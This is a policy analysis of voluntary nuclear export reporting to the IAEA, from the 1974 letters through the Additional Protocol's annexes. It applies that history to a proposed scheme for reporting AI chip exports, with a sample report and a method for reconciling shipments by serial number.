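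Some entries are outdated in less obvious ways. Mayhew points out that Annex II identifies coolant pumps partly by an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so an exporter may not report a pump that meets only the newer version. The section on reprocessing mainly describes the Purex process, which dissolves spent fuel in acid. It has no entry for electrorefiners, which separate the fuel's metals by passing an electric current through molten salt. Some developers of new reactors want to use them.

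Suppliers have continued to update their lists. In November 2025 the Zangger Committee, whose trigger list closely resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, added three processes for making or upgrading heavy water and removed an instrument that proved not to be specific to heavy-water plants. The IAEA published the new text as *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025). Licensing officials in the committee's 39 member states are supposed to use that list to decide whether a sale needs safeguards, and a much older list to decide whether to report it.

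Copying the suppliers' latest list into the annexes may not be the best way to update them, although both Rockwood and colleagues and Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues call it "low-hanging fruit". Suppliers use their lists to decide which sales need conditions, whereas the annexes exist to give the IAEA a fuller picture of a state's nuclear activities, as Mayhew (2022) stresses in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*. An item could matter for one purpose and not the other. For example, nuclear-grade graphite has become so much easier to obtain that Mayhew thinks experts might drop it from Annex II, though suppliers now control it by the kilogram.

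The protocol does not forbid adding dual-use goods to Annex II, its list of reportable exports. The committee that negotiated the protocol rejected a title for the annex that would have limited it to items especially designed for nuclear use. But Richard Hooper of the Secretariat told the committee in 1997 that some indicators are enough on their own to establish that a process for producing nuclear material is present, while others only suggest it. A rotor tube is the first kind of indicator, and a flow-forming machine is the second. Reports on every flow-forming machine would have covered part of what Khan's dealers sold to Libya, but they would also have included many sales to car-parts and aerospace firms, which IAEA staff would have had to sort through.

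### Why Article 16.b had gone unused

The protocol's negotiators expected the lists to need regular attention, so Article 16.b lets the Board amend them on the advice of an expert working group. When the Board approved the model protocol in 1997, it agreed to create such a group whenever anyone proposed an amendment. Goodman and Stern report that nobody had formally proposed one by 2023.

The procedure is simple mainly compared with amending a treaty. The committee that wrote the article rejected a suggestion that the Secretariat choose the experts, so governments would send their own. The group would follow the Board's practice, in effect working by consensus unless its members decided otherwise. Its report would have no legal force, and the Board could change or reject it. A government that disliked an amendment would therefore have several chances to stop it before it was adopted, but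 none afterwards, because the amendment would bind it automatically. That gives the government a reason to object early, and perhaps to oppose starting the process at all.

The one serious attempt to update the annexes failed. In 2005 the Board created another committee, Committee 25, and gave it two years to recommend ways of strengthening safeguards. The Secretariat suggested that the committee ask the Board for a working group on the annexes, and offered ideas for what to add, such as particle accelerators that could produce material for weapons. The suggestion drew what Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues call a "wide range of objections" when the committee discussed it on 26 and 27 September 2006. The committee ended without agreeing on any recommendations.

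Rockwood and colleagues say that Iran, which the Board had recently found in breach of its safeguards agreement, led the resistance. Other governments distrusted the states behind the exercise because intelligence about Iraqi weapons had been misused before the 2003 invasion. On this account, the objections had little to do with the equipment itself, such as valves or heat exchangers. Later writers concluded that experts should handle any revision and that it should start quietly. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues propose starting with informal talks between the Secretariat and a few countries that make the technology, gradually including more countries, and turning to Article 16.b near the end. This approach has some appeal, but the Group of 77 might object to a revision that began among suppliers.

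There are also more ordinary obstacles. Governments may fear having to change the national laws and regulations that put the annexes into effect. The Secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to go first. Delay also makes the task bigger, since a government would have faced a handful of changes in 1998 but faced 25 years' worth by 2023. Mayhew worries that after such long disuse, invoking the procedure at all becomes a political act. In 2019, Rockwood and colleagues thought an amendment was unlikely in the near or medium term, and proposed a standing working group with no deadline for reaching a conclusion.

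### Updating the voluntary list first

Goodman and Stern suggest that the Board could update the list used by the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, which still exists. The Board can do this without a working group and without giving any state a new duty. Willing suppliers could then report from the updated list, and the IAEA could judge how useful the extra information was before anyone had to decide about Annex II. Goodman and Stern recall that in 1992 and 1993, too, governments that would not accept an obligation let others report voluntarily.

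The Board used this procedure in 1994 and 1996 to update the list within about eight months of a change by the suppliers. The Secretariat stopped proposing amendments after the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, so the voluntary list stopped changing at the same time as Annex II, although the protocol did not require that.

It is less certain that a revived scheme would produce many reports. Few participating states had sent any by 2022, and the ones most likely to volunteer are established suppliers with good export controls, whose sales worry the IAEA least. But these suppliers make much of the equipment that Annex II omits, and some of their customers have no protocol. The suppliers would not need to wait for the Board before reporting such equipment. Reports on the IAEA's form are meant to give an Annex II entry number, but Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues explained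 in 2014 that a government could already choose a general section heading instead and enter the details of an unlisted item.

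## Why states volunteered, and whether it led to obligation

In their letters to the IAEA, the nuclear-weapon states said only that they would report their trade in nuclear material to assist the agency's safeguards. Any other motive has to be inferred from the timing and from which states volunteered and which held back. The inference that fits best is that the IAEA needed the information and that governments that already licensed exports could supply it with little extra work. India's nuclear test of May 1974 may have hastened the first letters, but it does not explain their contents. The 1993 scheme was a response to Iraq. The Additional Protocol took its list of reportable exports from that scheme, but the IAEA's staff had asked for a binding agreement a year before the scheme, and the protocol would probably have required export reports without it.

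### The letters of July 1974

The IAEA says that the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States described themselves as acting "in the interest of assisting the Agency in its safeguards activities". That may well be true, but it does not explain why they wrote in July 1974, and neither do the readily available American and British records on nuclear exports from those years. Those records are a small part of what the archives hold, so a file on the letters may still turn up.

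The order of events does at least limit the possibilities:

- February and March 1973: American and Soviet officials discuss which exports should require safeguards.
- 25 March 1974: An American interagency committee proposes talks with other nuclear suppliers.
- 18 May 1974: India explodes a nuclear device.
- 10 July 1974: The three governments write to the IAEA about reporting nuclear material.
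- 31 July 1974: Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, discusses a meeting of suppliers with his staff.
- 22 August 1974: Supplier governments send the IAEA their trigger list.
- May 1975: The NPT holds its first review conference.

India's test came 53 days before the letters. If the letters were a response to it, three governments on both sides of the Cold War had to agree on a common promise in that time. This was possible because their officials were already working together on exports. A British Foreign Office file, *Implementation of Article III of the non-proliferation treaty 1973* (1973), includes an American report on talks in early 1973 in which the Soviet side proposed additions to the trigger list. But such contacts also make it more plausible that the governments were preparing the letters before the test.

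The best-documented supplier response to India's 1974 nuclear test began after the letters. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history based on British archives, traces the Nuclear Suppliers Group to a discussion Kissinger held on 31 July.

The letters would also have been an odd response to India's nuclear test. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards and that used heavy water from the United States. The letters covered neither reactors nor heavy water, and Canada, a non-nuclear-weapon state, did not sign one. A government trying to prevent another such test would have started with equipment. The test could still have persuaded the three governments to send their already drafted promise sooner.

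The coming review conference is a better explanation, at least on timing. The three governments were the only nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, and so the only ones that would have to defend their record there. The *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), which the US National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee wrote before India's test, warned that badly timed talks among suppliers risked "overloading the circuit and producing hostile reactions" at the conference. The committee feared that importing states would resent new restrictions. A promise to send information to the IAEA restricted nobody's purchases, so it would have been safer to bring to the conference.

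No available document makes that connection. Any evidence for it may be in a different set of files, because an American memorandum at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library says that officials wanted to keep conference strategy out of their talks with the Soviet Union about exports. The conference did take note of what suppliers had done, but the paragraph of its final document that the Zangger Committee quotes is about the safeguards that suppliers required from buyers, the subject of the August letters.

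Commercial rivalry is well documented as a motive for common export rules. The American plan of March 1974 expected that such rules would cost the United States little and might prevent large losses of equipment and enrichment sales "by equalizing terms among suppliers". It proposed talks on four subjects:

- the supply of highly enriched uranium;
- the supply of plutonium;
- the protection of nuclear material against theft;
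- exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Reporting to the IAEA was not one of them.

The letters did not put suppliers on equal terms, because France, a major competitor, did not send one for another ten years. The three governments went ahead without it, but they were less relaxed about conditions of supply. According to Stewart, the British and Americans spent much of the 1970s looking for ways to persuade France to sell only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. A supplier that insists on this condition can lose the sale to one that does not. Reporting a sale confidentially after it has been agreed rarely puts the sale at risk, which may be why the three could accept French abstention.

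Non-nuclear-weapon states had complained since the 1960s that safeguards would burden their industries and spare those of the nuclear-weapon states. In December 1967 the United States and the United Kingdom responded by offering to accept safeguards on their own civilian plants. The complaint still mattered in July 1974, because Italy, Japan and West Germany had signed the NPT but not ratified it. Export reports would have been a weak answer to it, because they involved some paperwork for the nuclear-weapon states but no inspections of their factories.

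The Soviet position also counts against this explanation. Moscow promised export reports in 1974 but did not offer any of its civilian plants for safeguards until 1982. If it wanted to share the burden, it chose the lightest part. British officials showed a similar preference in 1975, when two of their aims for the suppliers' guidelines were to leave Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state untouched and to avoid unnecessary burdens on its industry. The July 1974 letters satisfied both aims, although the officials were discussing a different arrangement.

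The remaining explanation is practical. The IAEA was beginning to apply comprehensive safeguards agreements, which would soon cover the large nuclear industries of western Europe and Japan. It could not match most international transfers without reports from the nuclear-weapon states and, according to Nardi's 1986 recollection, those states recognised this. They already had the information in their export files. This explanation accounts for the contents of the letters, including the high threshold and the absence of any inspection, better than the alternatives. But it rests on Nardi's recollection and the letters themselves, and a document from 1974 could overturn it.

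### France in 1984 and China in 1991

France's recorded objections in 1974 concerned export rules in general. When the United States proposed a conference of suppliers, the U.S. Embassy in Paris reported that French officials clearly opposed multinational rule-making structures. The officials also asked whether safeguards would apply to exports to nuclear-weapon states. Stewart adds that France considered it discriminatory to tie exports to the NPT and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology sales to communist countries. France was willing to harmonise rules so that suppliers did not undercut one another.

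None of this was an objection to giving the IAEA information. By writing its own letter in 1984, France could volunteer information, as the other three had, without joining the NPT or submitting to a group's decisions. In the letter, as the IAEA published it, France does not mention the NPT and gives helping the agency with safeguards as its only reason. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, so the letter did not come out of bargaining there.

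It is unclear why France chose 1984. Its voluntary offer agreement had been in force since 1981, so it already accepted some IAEA safeguards while staying outside the treaty. It also had a practical interest, because French plants reprocessed spent fuel from Japan and West Germany, whose governments had to report those shipments to the IAEA. If France confirmed the arrivals, its customers would have fewer unmatched transfers to explain. This is only a plausible reading of French interests, and no known French document supports it.

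China could hardly have volunteered in 1974, because it did not join the IAEA until January 1984. Its letter of November 1991 has almost the same wording as the French one and gives the same reason, but the context was different. China had announced in August 1991 that it would join the NPT, and did so the following March. As it prepared to join, it may have wanted to adopt a practice that the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty already followed. France announced its decision to join only in June 1991, seven years after its letter, so preparation for membership cannot explain both letters.

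China was also under criticism for its exports. In April 1991, press reports revealed that it was building a research reactor in Algeria, which was then outside the NPT. A promise to report exports might have eased some of that criticism, but the promise did not cover reactors and would not have covered China's small uranium sale to Iran that year. If China made the promise to repair its reputation, it gave up little freedom to sell.

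### The 1993 scheme

The motives for the 1993 scheme are easier to establish because there are surviving records of governments arguing about it in the Board. They were discussing it because of Iraq. Rosenthal and colleagues quote Hans Blix telling a US Senate committee in 1991 that the inspection system should have "sharper teeth". He said the agency needed export data, among other things.

He wanted to use them to justify requests for special inspections. In November 1991 the Secretariat sent the Board a paper that listed information about exports of sensitive equipment among the possible grounds for such a request. The paper asked states to provide information voluntarily. It also proposed using intelligence from member states, which several governments disliked. Germany and Belgium complained in February 1992 that the Board's decision on special inspections had left out any reference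 to information from third parties. An export report is also third-party information about the buyer, but it comes from a licence file instead of an intelligence service, which probably made it easier for governments to accept.

Embarrassment over sales to Iraq is a likely motive, particularly for Germany, whose companies had been prominent suppliers of Iraq's centrifuge programme. Rosenthal and colleagues do not record any government admitting to it. In the Board, governments talked about detection, cost and national law. France came closest to an admission when it said that better information on uranium might have prevented the events in Iraq. Embarrassment also cannot explain why every state volunteered. Ireland and Luxembourg had little nuclear industry to be embarrassed about, but they joined the offer because they were following a common position of the European Community's twelve members.

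The wish to avoid verification is better documented, since the Community made its offer conditional on the IAEA not routinely checking the information. This explains the form of the scheme, but governments that only wanted to avoid inspectors could have offered nothing. Perhaps they hoped that voluntary reports would prevent something stricter. If so, they failed within four years, when the same governments agreed to a protocol that allows inspectors to follow up a suspicious report.

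There was also a legal reason to start with volunteers. In the same period, the Board asked states to give the IAEA design information much earlier, as soon as they decided to build a plant. It could do this through the existing safeguards agreements, which already required design information and left the timing to supplementary arrangements. The agreements had no provision on equipment exports that the Board could tighten in the same way, so it could only set up a voluntary scheme unless each state accepted a new agreement.

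The work involved in reporting again helps to explain which states volunteered, but less well than in 1974. Western European suppliers could draw on their licence files, while many developing countries saw little benefit in the scheme and worried about losing technical assistance. Even where reports were easy to write, the law could be an obstacle. Japan had a large nuclear industry and a capable administration, yet it opposed the equipment proposals in 1992 because it would have had to change its laws.

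### Did volunteering cause the obligation?

There is strong evidence that the scheme only supplied the wording for a duty in the Additional Protocol that governments would have accepted anyway, rather than making them willing to accept it. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the limits agreed in 1993 carried over to the protocol "with only a few changes", and the Secretariat told the negotiators that it wanted to turn the voluntary reports into an obligation.

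The European Community's 1992 offer is the most detailed example of what volunteers were willing to report, and comparing it with the Additional Protocol shows how much of the offer was kept.

| | Community offer, 1992 | Additional Protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government reports | Approved export licences | Actual exports |
| Goods covered | Suppliers' trigger list | Nearly the same list, as Annex II |
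| Quantity | Not mentioned | Required |
| Recipient | Country and consignee | Location of intended use |
| Declared end use | Included | Not required as a separate item |
| Deadline | 60 days after each quarter | 60 days after each quarter |
| Routine verification | None | None, but the IAEA may follow up inconsistencies |

The negotiators kept the list and the calendar almost intact but changed much of the information that each report must contain. Few governments had sent reports, so there was little reporting habit to carry over.

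Annex I, the list of manufacturing activities, became binding just as Annex II did, even though it had no voluntary forerunner. Governments argued for months about commercial secrecy, maintenance and tritium in Annex I, whereas they accepted Annex II with hardly a comment. Similarly, the Secretariat left uranium production out of the reports it recommended to the Board in January 1993, but the protocol requires states to declare annual national production from their uranium mines and concentration plants.

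The scheme therefore seems to have spared the negotiators from having to settle in 1996 and 1997 whether a suppliers' club could write the list for everyone. That dispute might have delayed the text or shortened the list. It probably would not have kept export reports out altogether, because the committee settled harder disputes over Annex I.

The first argument against a larger role for the voluntary scheme is the order of events. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat was already asking the Board to request a protocol in January 1992. No government had yet volunteered a report on equipment. Iraq could explain both steps, since it created the demand for export information that governments met first with the scheme and later with the protocol. The scheme could therefore have preceded the protocol without helping to bring it about.

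Other events between 1992 and 1997 also helped make reporting an obligation. In North Korea, samples from a reprocessing plant contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. Blix asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The plutonium had come from North Korea's own reactor, so export reports would have contributed little. But the case persuaded governments that the IAEA needed more information and wider access. They provided both through a new agreement, which included binding equipment reports.

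The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, gave the agency a recent model of binding declarations and inspections. Blix brought ideas from it to the February 1993 Board meeting. The Board endorsed the voluntary scheme at that meeting, while developing countries mostly opposed the stronger measures Blix had raised.

Rosenthal and colleagues also list what they think made the protocol possible: American leadership, the persistence of Blix and his staff, a compromise over costs, and the willingness of the nuclear-weapon states to accept some of the measures themselves. They add Iraq, North Korea and the growing membership of the NPT. They do not list the voluntary scheme as a cause, although they treat it as the source of Annex II.

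Germany illustrates why American leadership mattered. It had joined the Community's voluntary offer in 1992 and supported the ready-made export list in 1997, but volunteering export data had not made its government keener on the rest of the protocol. The political scientist Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues cite, wrote in 1998 that Germany at first tried to slow the wider negotiation. It changed position after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl.

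A few cases give no sign that volunteering made states more likely to accept an obligation later. If it had, early supporters of reporting should also have been early parties to the protocol. Japan opposed the equipment proposals in 1992 but had a protocol in force by December 1999. The European Community countries, which had volunteered as a group, did not have theirs in force until April 2004. Egypt supported universal reporting in 1992 but had not signed a protocol by the end of 2023. These cases are not a proper test, because the Europeans had to coordinate their ratifications and Egypt mainly wanted other states to be covered.

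The promises about nuclear material may be a case where a duty followed volunteering. Goodman and Stern say that all five nuclear-weapon states later made these promises binding through their voluntary offer agreements. But the French and Chinese agreements predate those countries' letters, so the promise came before the duty only for the other three. Even there, the letters may not have led to the agreements, because the United Kingdom and the United States had offered to accept safeguards in 1967, seven years before their letters. Equipment reports became a treaty duty just four years after the Board endorsed them, although few governments had sent any. It helped that the proposal for these reports already existed when governments were negotiating a new agreement.

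The older letters may have helped the 1993 scheme a little. In a January 1992 paper, the Secretariat recognised that some states had undertaken unilaterally to report nuclear material, and it proposed to fill the remaining gaps. France, the United Kingdom and the United States readily agreed to report such trade, which was easy because they had been reporting much of it for years. China had sent its letter only three months earlier and was still hesitant about equipment.

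### Soft law and cheap promises

Scholars of international law call commitments like these soft law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), describe legal arrangements along three dimensions: how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give an outside body to interpret and apply them. An arrangement is softer when it is weaker on any of the three.

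The 1993 scheme was soft mainly in that it did not bind anyone. Its equipment list was technical and exact, and it gave the IAEA a limited role in receiving reports and asking about inconsistencies. The Additional Protocol kept roughly the same precision, made reporting a legal duty, and gave the agency more power to follow up.

Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often choose soft law because it is quicker to agree on, intrudes less on their sovereignty, and lets them try an arrangement before they know how burdensome it will be. All three reasons were present in 1993. The Board could act without new agreements, no state had to change its laws unless it chose to take part, and Sweden and Egypt wanted trial periods. But governments learn from a trial only if enough of them take part, and the Board could not have learned much about how well the system worked from eight reporting states.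 It did get an agreed list from the exercise.

Abbott and Snidal think soft law can be a step toward binding law, but also a satisfactory arrangement in its own right. The letters on nuclear material could be an example of either. According to Goodman and Stern, governments later turned them into binding commitments. But in 2016 Gilligan and colleagues still described the reports as voluntary, and wanted to improve them without making them mandatory.

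In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states might keep most of their treaty commitments, without much threat of punishment, because they chose commitments that required little change. Other scholars had taken this compliance as evidence that enforcement was less important than many people supposed. Downs and his co-authors measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

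Much of the nuclear record fits this objection. Governments promised reports on sales that they already licensed, set a threshold that left out small shipments, and kept inspectors away. A supplier's calculation for one sale looks roughly like this:

expected cost of reporting = paperwork + (chance of losing the sale × profit on the sale)

A government's readiness to report ordinary nuclear sales is little evidence of what it would do with a suspicious one. In an invented example, the paperwork costs $1,000 and the profit on the sale is $10 million. An ordinary power company does not mind the IAEA knowing what it buys, so reporting is very unlikely to lose the sale and costs the seller about $1,000. If a secretive buyer has a 50 per cent chance of cancelling because of the report, the expected cost is $5,001,000. The IAEA had to ask repeatedly before the state that sold uranium to Iran in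 1991 would confirm the sale.

The objection fits export reporting less well in one respect. In the agreements that Downs and his co-authors had in mind, a state gives something up so that others will do the same, but an export report mainly exposes the buyer. A form that takes a supplier an hour to fill in can reveal another country's secret centrifuge plant, so a commitment that is shallow for the supplier can still be valuable to the IAEA.

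Most of the states that offered information in 1992 had sent nothing by September 1993, even though reporting was supposedly easy. The scheme was still new and some states were waiting for regulations, but a government also gained very little from being among the first to report. For states that accepted the protocol, failing to report became a breach of an agreement, which the IAEA could take to its Board. Suppliers that have not accepted a protocol, such as Pakistan, have no such obligation.

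## What a voluntary report on AI chip exports would contain

A government reporting its AI chip exports could start with the four facts that the Additional Protocol requires for nuclear equipment: what the item is, how many left, when they left, and where the buyer will use them. It would also need to report the chips' serial numbers and total computing capacity. Most of this information is already in company records and licence files, but it is spread over several countries. The United States, where companies design most of the leading chips, often has no customs record of them, because many go from Asian factories to the buyer without passing through an American port. Even complete export reports would miss chips that a country uses at home, computing power that foreigners rent, and chips that a buyer later resells.

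### From the design to the data center

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training and running AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type that companies first sold for video games. A reporting scheme needs a sharper definition, and American export rules have one. They rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

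1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The main entry on the American control list covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, with a lower threshold for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. An official can check whether a chip meets these thresholds from its data sheet. Most entries on the nuclear lists depend instead on what the maker designed the item for.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI hardware, counts the main components of a finished chip as the logic die, which does the calculating, high-bandwidth memory, and the advanced packaging that joins them. For an American design on its way to a data center in Malaysia, the steps might be:

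| Step | Usual place | What the government there could report |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | The company's sales, from its own records |
| Making the logic die | Taiwan | Dies made for each designer |
| Making the memory | South Korea | Memory exports and their destinations |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Finished chips leaving the country |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Malaysia or Mexico | Servers exported and the chips inside them |
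| Installation | Malaysia | Chips received, their location and any later export |

Companies can assemble servers close to the buyer. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn had been building server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and that the American company Supermicro had a new plant there with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. If a Johor factory puts Taiwanese-made chips into servers for a nearby data center, the chips pass through customs in Taiwan and Malaysia but not in the United States. American law still applies, because the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology under its foreign direct product rule. Nvidia knows that it sold the chips, but its customer may have been the server maker rather than the data center.

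Customs figures are incomplete even for chips that do enter the United States. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that the country needs net imports of about 15 per cent of the world's chip production. Yet the United States reports importing only $40 billion worth of chips, or 3 per cent of world imports. The likely reason is that most chips arrive inside computers, phones and servers, and customs officers record only the devices.

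The designer's home state therefore has the most complete information, because the company's sales records cover every route. The state that ships the finished servers has better evidence that particular chips left on a particular day, so a scheme would be stronger with reports from both states.

Reports on components would allow a rough check on either. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to calculate the memory, packaging and silicon wafers used to make a given number of chips. The calculation also works in reverse. In a hypothetical case, if each chip takes six stacks of memory and a packaging plant received 60,000 stacks, the plant cannot have finished more than 10,000 chips. If its customers reported buying 12,000, some of the records would have to be wrong. IAEA analysts do a similar calculation with rotor tubes and centrifuges.

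### What the United States collects

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which receives American companies' reports on Annex II exports, also runs the controls on AI chips. It has no general report on chip exports, and what it learns about a sale depends on whether the sale needs a licence.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Information for the government |
|---|---|---|
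| Licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery | In force since November 2023 | An application for each sale |
| Case-by-case licences for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau | In force since January 2026 | Certificates on American supply, testing and customer checks |
| Licences for five more countries and for large-scale remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | Applications, and monthly reports on some exempt sales |
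| AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawn in November 2026 | None |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Would add location or inventory monitoring, and reports of diversion |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Bill that has passed the Senate | Would reward whistleblowers |

The November rule is the most important for reporting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than most to pass them on. The rule is binding, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. A sale to a company with an American headquarters or parent needs no licence, but the exporter must report it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*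 (2026), another law firm's account, says the report is due by the first business day of the following month. This is the closest American law comes to an Annex II declaration for chips, and it is much faster than the quarterly nuclear declaration.

These files leave out large parts of the trade. A European data center with ordinary customers can still buy American chips without a licence. Under the rule, suppliers should also find out who a foreign data center's customers are, but they keep that information themselves and produce it if asked. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

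Licence files also record approved exports, which may never be shipped. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to records that a congressional committee chairman released that November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). China had raised the same problem with licences in the protocol negotiations.

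Congress may soon require more. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act, which was not yet law, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor a buyer's inventory.

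### What Taiwan and Malaysia collect

Taiwan requires an export permit for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers that need particular scrutiny. It does not publish the permit files, but it does publish trade statistics. Tom's Hardware used them to report that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cited the same Taiwanese agency but gave $2.40 billion for that month. Neither figure shows how many AI chips were in the computers or which company bought them. To include this information in a voluntary report, Taiwan would have to go back to exporters' invoices.

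Malaysia both buys and supplies servers. In March 2025 its trade minister said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia introduced controls on the export, transit and transhipment of powerful American AI chips. The controls cover chips leaving the country, but Malaysian officials know much less about those entering it. Johari Abdul Ghani, the current trade minister, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of the importers.

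Such a list would in effect be the kind of supplier's report that the IAEA's staff suggested in 1993 for countries with poor import records.

Malaysia also plans a law that would make data centers disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, and it would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, so Chinese-made chips would not be counted. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that the minister had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers. Electricity use would be a poor substitute because the number of chips in a building cannot be worked out from its power bill.

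### A sample report

Suppose a factory in State A assembles servers with eight H200 chips each, and exports 1,250 of these servers to a data center in State B in the first quarter of a year. State A's voluntary report might look like this.

| Field | Already in Annex II reports? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Nvidia H200 chips, in eight-chip servers |
| Quantity | Yes | 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers |
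| Location of intended use | Yes | Name and address of the data center in State B |
| Date of export | Yes | 4,000 chips on 12 January, 4,000 on 20 February and 2,000 on 28 March |
| Serial numbers | No | One for each chip, in an attached file |
| Total computing capacity | No | About 160 million TPP |

Serial numbers prevent double counting. If Taiwan reports 10,000 chips going to Malaysia, and Malaysia later reports the same chips going to Thailand in finished servers, the reports add up to 20,000 chips. The serial numbers would show that there are only 10,000. They would also identify a chip that turns up somewhere else a year later. Identifying moved chips matters more than identifying most moved nuclear equipment, because a buyer can pull a server out of its rack and sell it in an afternoon.

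The capacity field is necessary because the number of chips becomes a worse measure of their computing power each year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google grew by about 65 per cent in number between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Capacity would also let readers compare chips from different makers, and officials can calculate it from the model and the quantity.

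The report leaves out the price, the data center's customers and the models they train. Exporters would dislike disclosing the price, and they often don't know the other two. A competitor could learn a good deal about who is buying what even from the six fields in the table. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post on Malaysia's planned law, thinks the first priority should be a secure and confidential way to report. The IAEA has confidentiality rules for nuclear export reports, but no international body yet receives reports on chips, so State A would have to send its report to State B's government or to a body the two states chose.

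Under the Additional Protocol's schedule, the report would be due on 30 May, four and a half months after the first 4,000 chips were exported. Under the monthly deadline in the new American rule, officials would learn of that export by early February.

### Matching the two sides

State B's government now collects its own figures, also invented. The data center says it had received 6,720 of the chips by 31 March:

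10,000 sent − 6,720 received = 3,280 to explain

The two governments compare serial numbers, as the IAEA compares batch names in transit matching, and divide the difference.

| Explanation | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 2,000 | The shipment of 28 March arrived on 9 April and is in State B's next report |
| Re-export | 480 | The chips passed through a free port in State B, and State C reports receiving the same serial numbers |
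| Unexplained loss | 800 | The serial numbers are in no other report |

The last line could still have an innocent explanation, such as 100 servers in a warehouse or a mistake in the attached file. But the 800 chips have a combined capacity of about 12.8 million TPP, enough to train a sizeable model. State B's officials would have a list of serial numbers and a named consignee to ask about. Without the serial numbers, they could not be sure that State C's 480 chips were the same ones.

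A dishonest buyer could get around this by reporting all 800 chips as received and selling them afterwards, since the two reports would then agree. To find the loss, investigators would have to count the chips at the data center later and compare the total with imports minus exports, as the IAEA does for uranium.

One such comparison, for the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, is partly public. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, a difference of about 50,000. The reports do not prove that the missing chips went to China, and Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under export law extremely seriously. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List of foreign parties that face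 special licence requirements.

A count of chips is reliable only if the inspector can recognise a real one. In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of Supermicro over the alleged diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the accused allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to get through audits. A serial number on a label would not expose a dummy, but modern GPUs can prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place could send a chip a message and receive a signed answer. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. In late November 2026 Nvidia said it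 would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track where their processors are.

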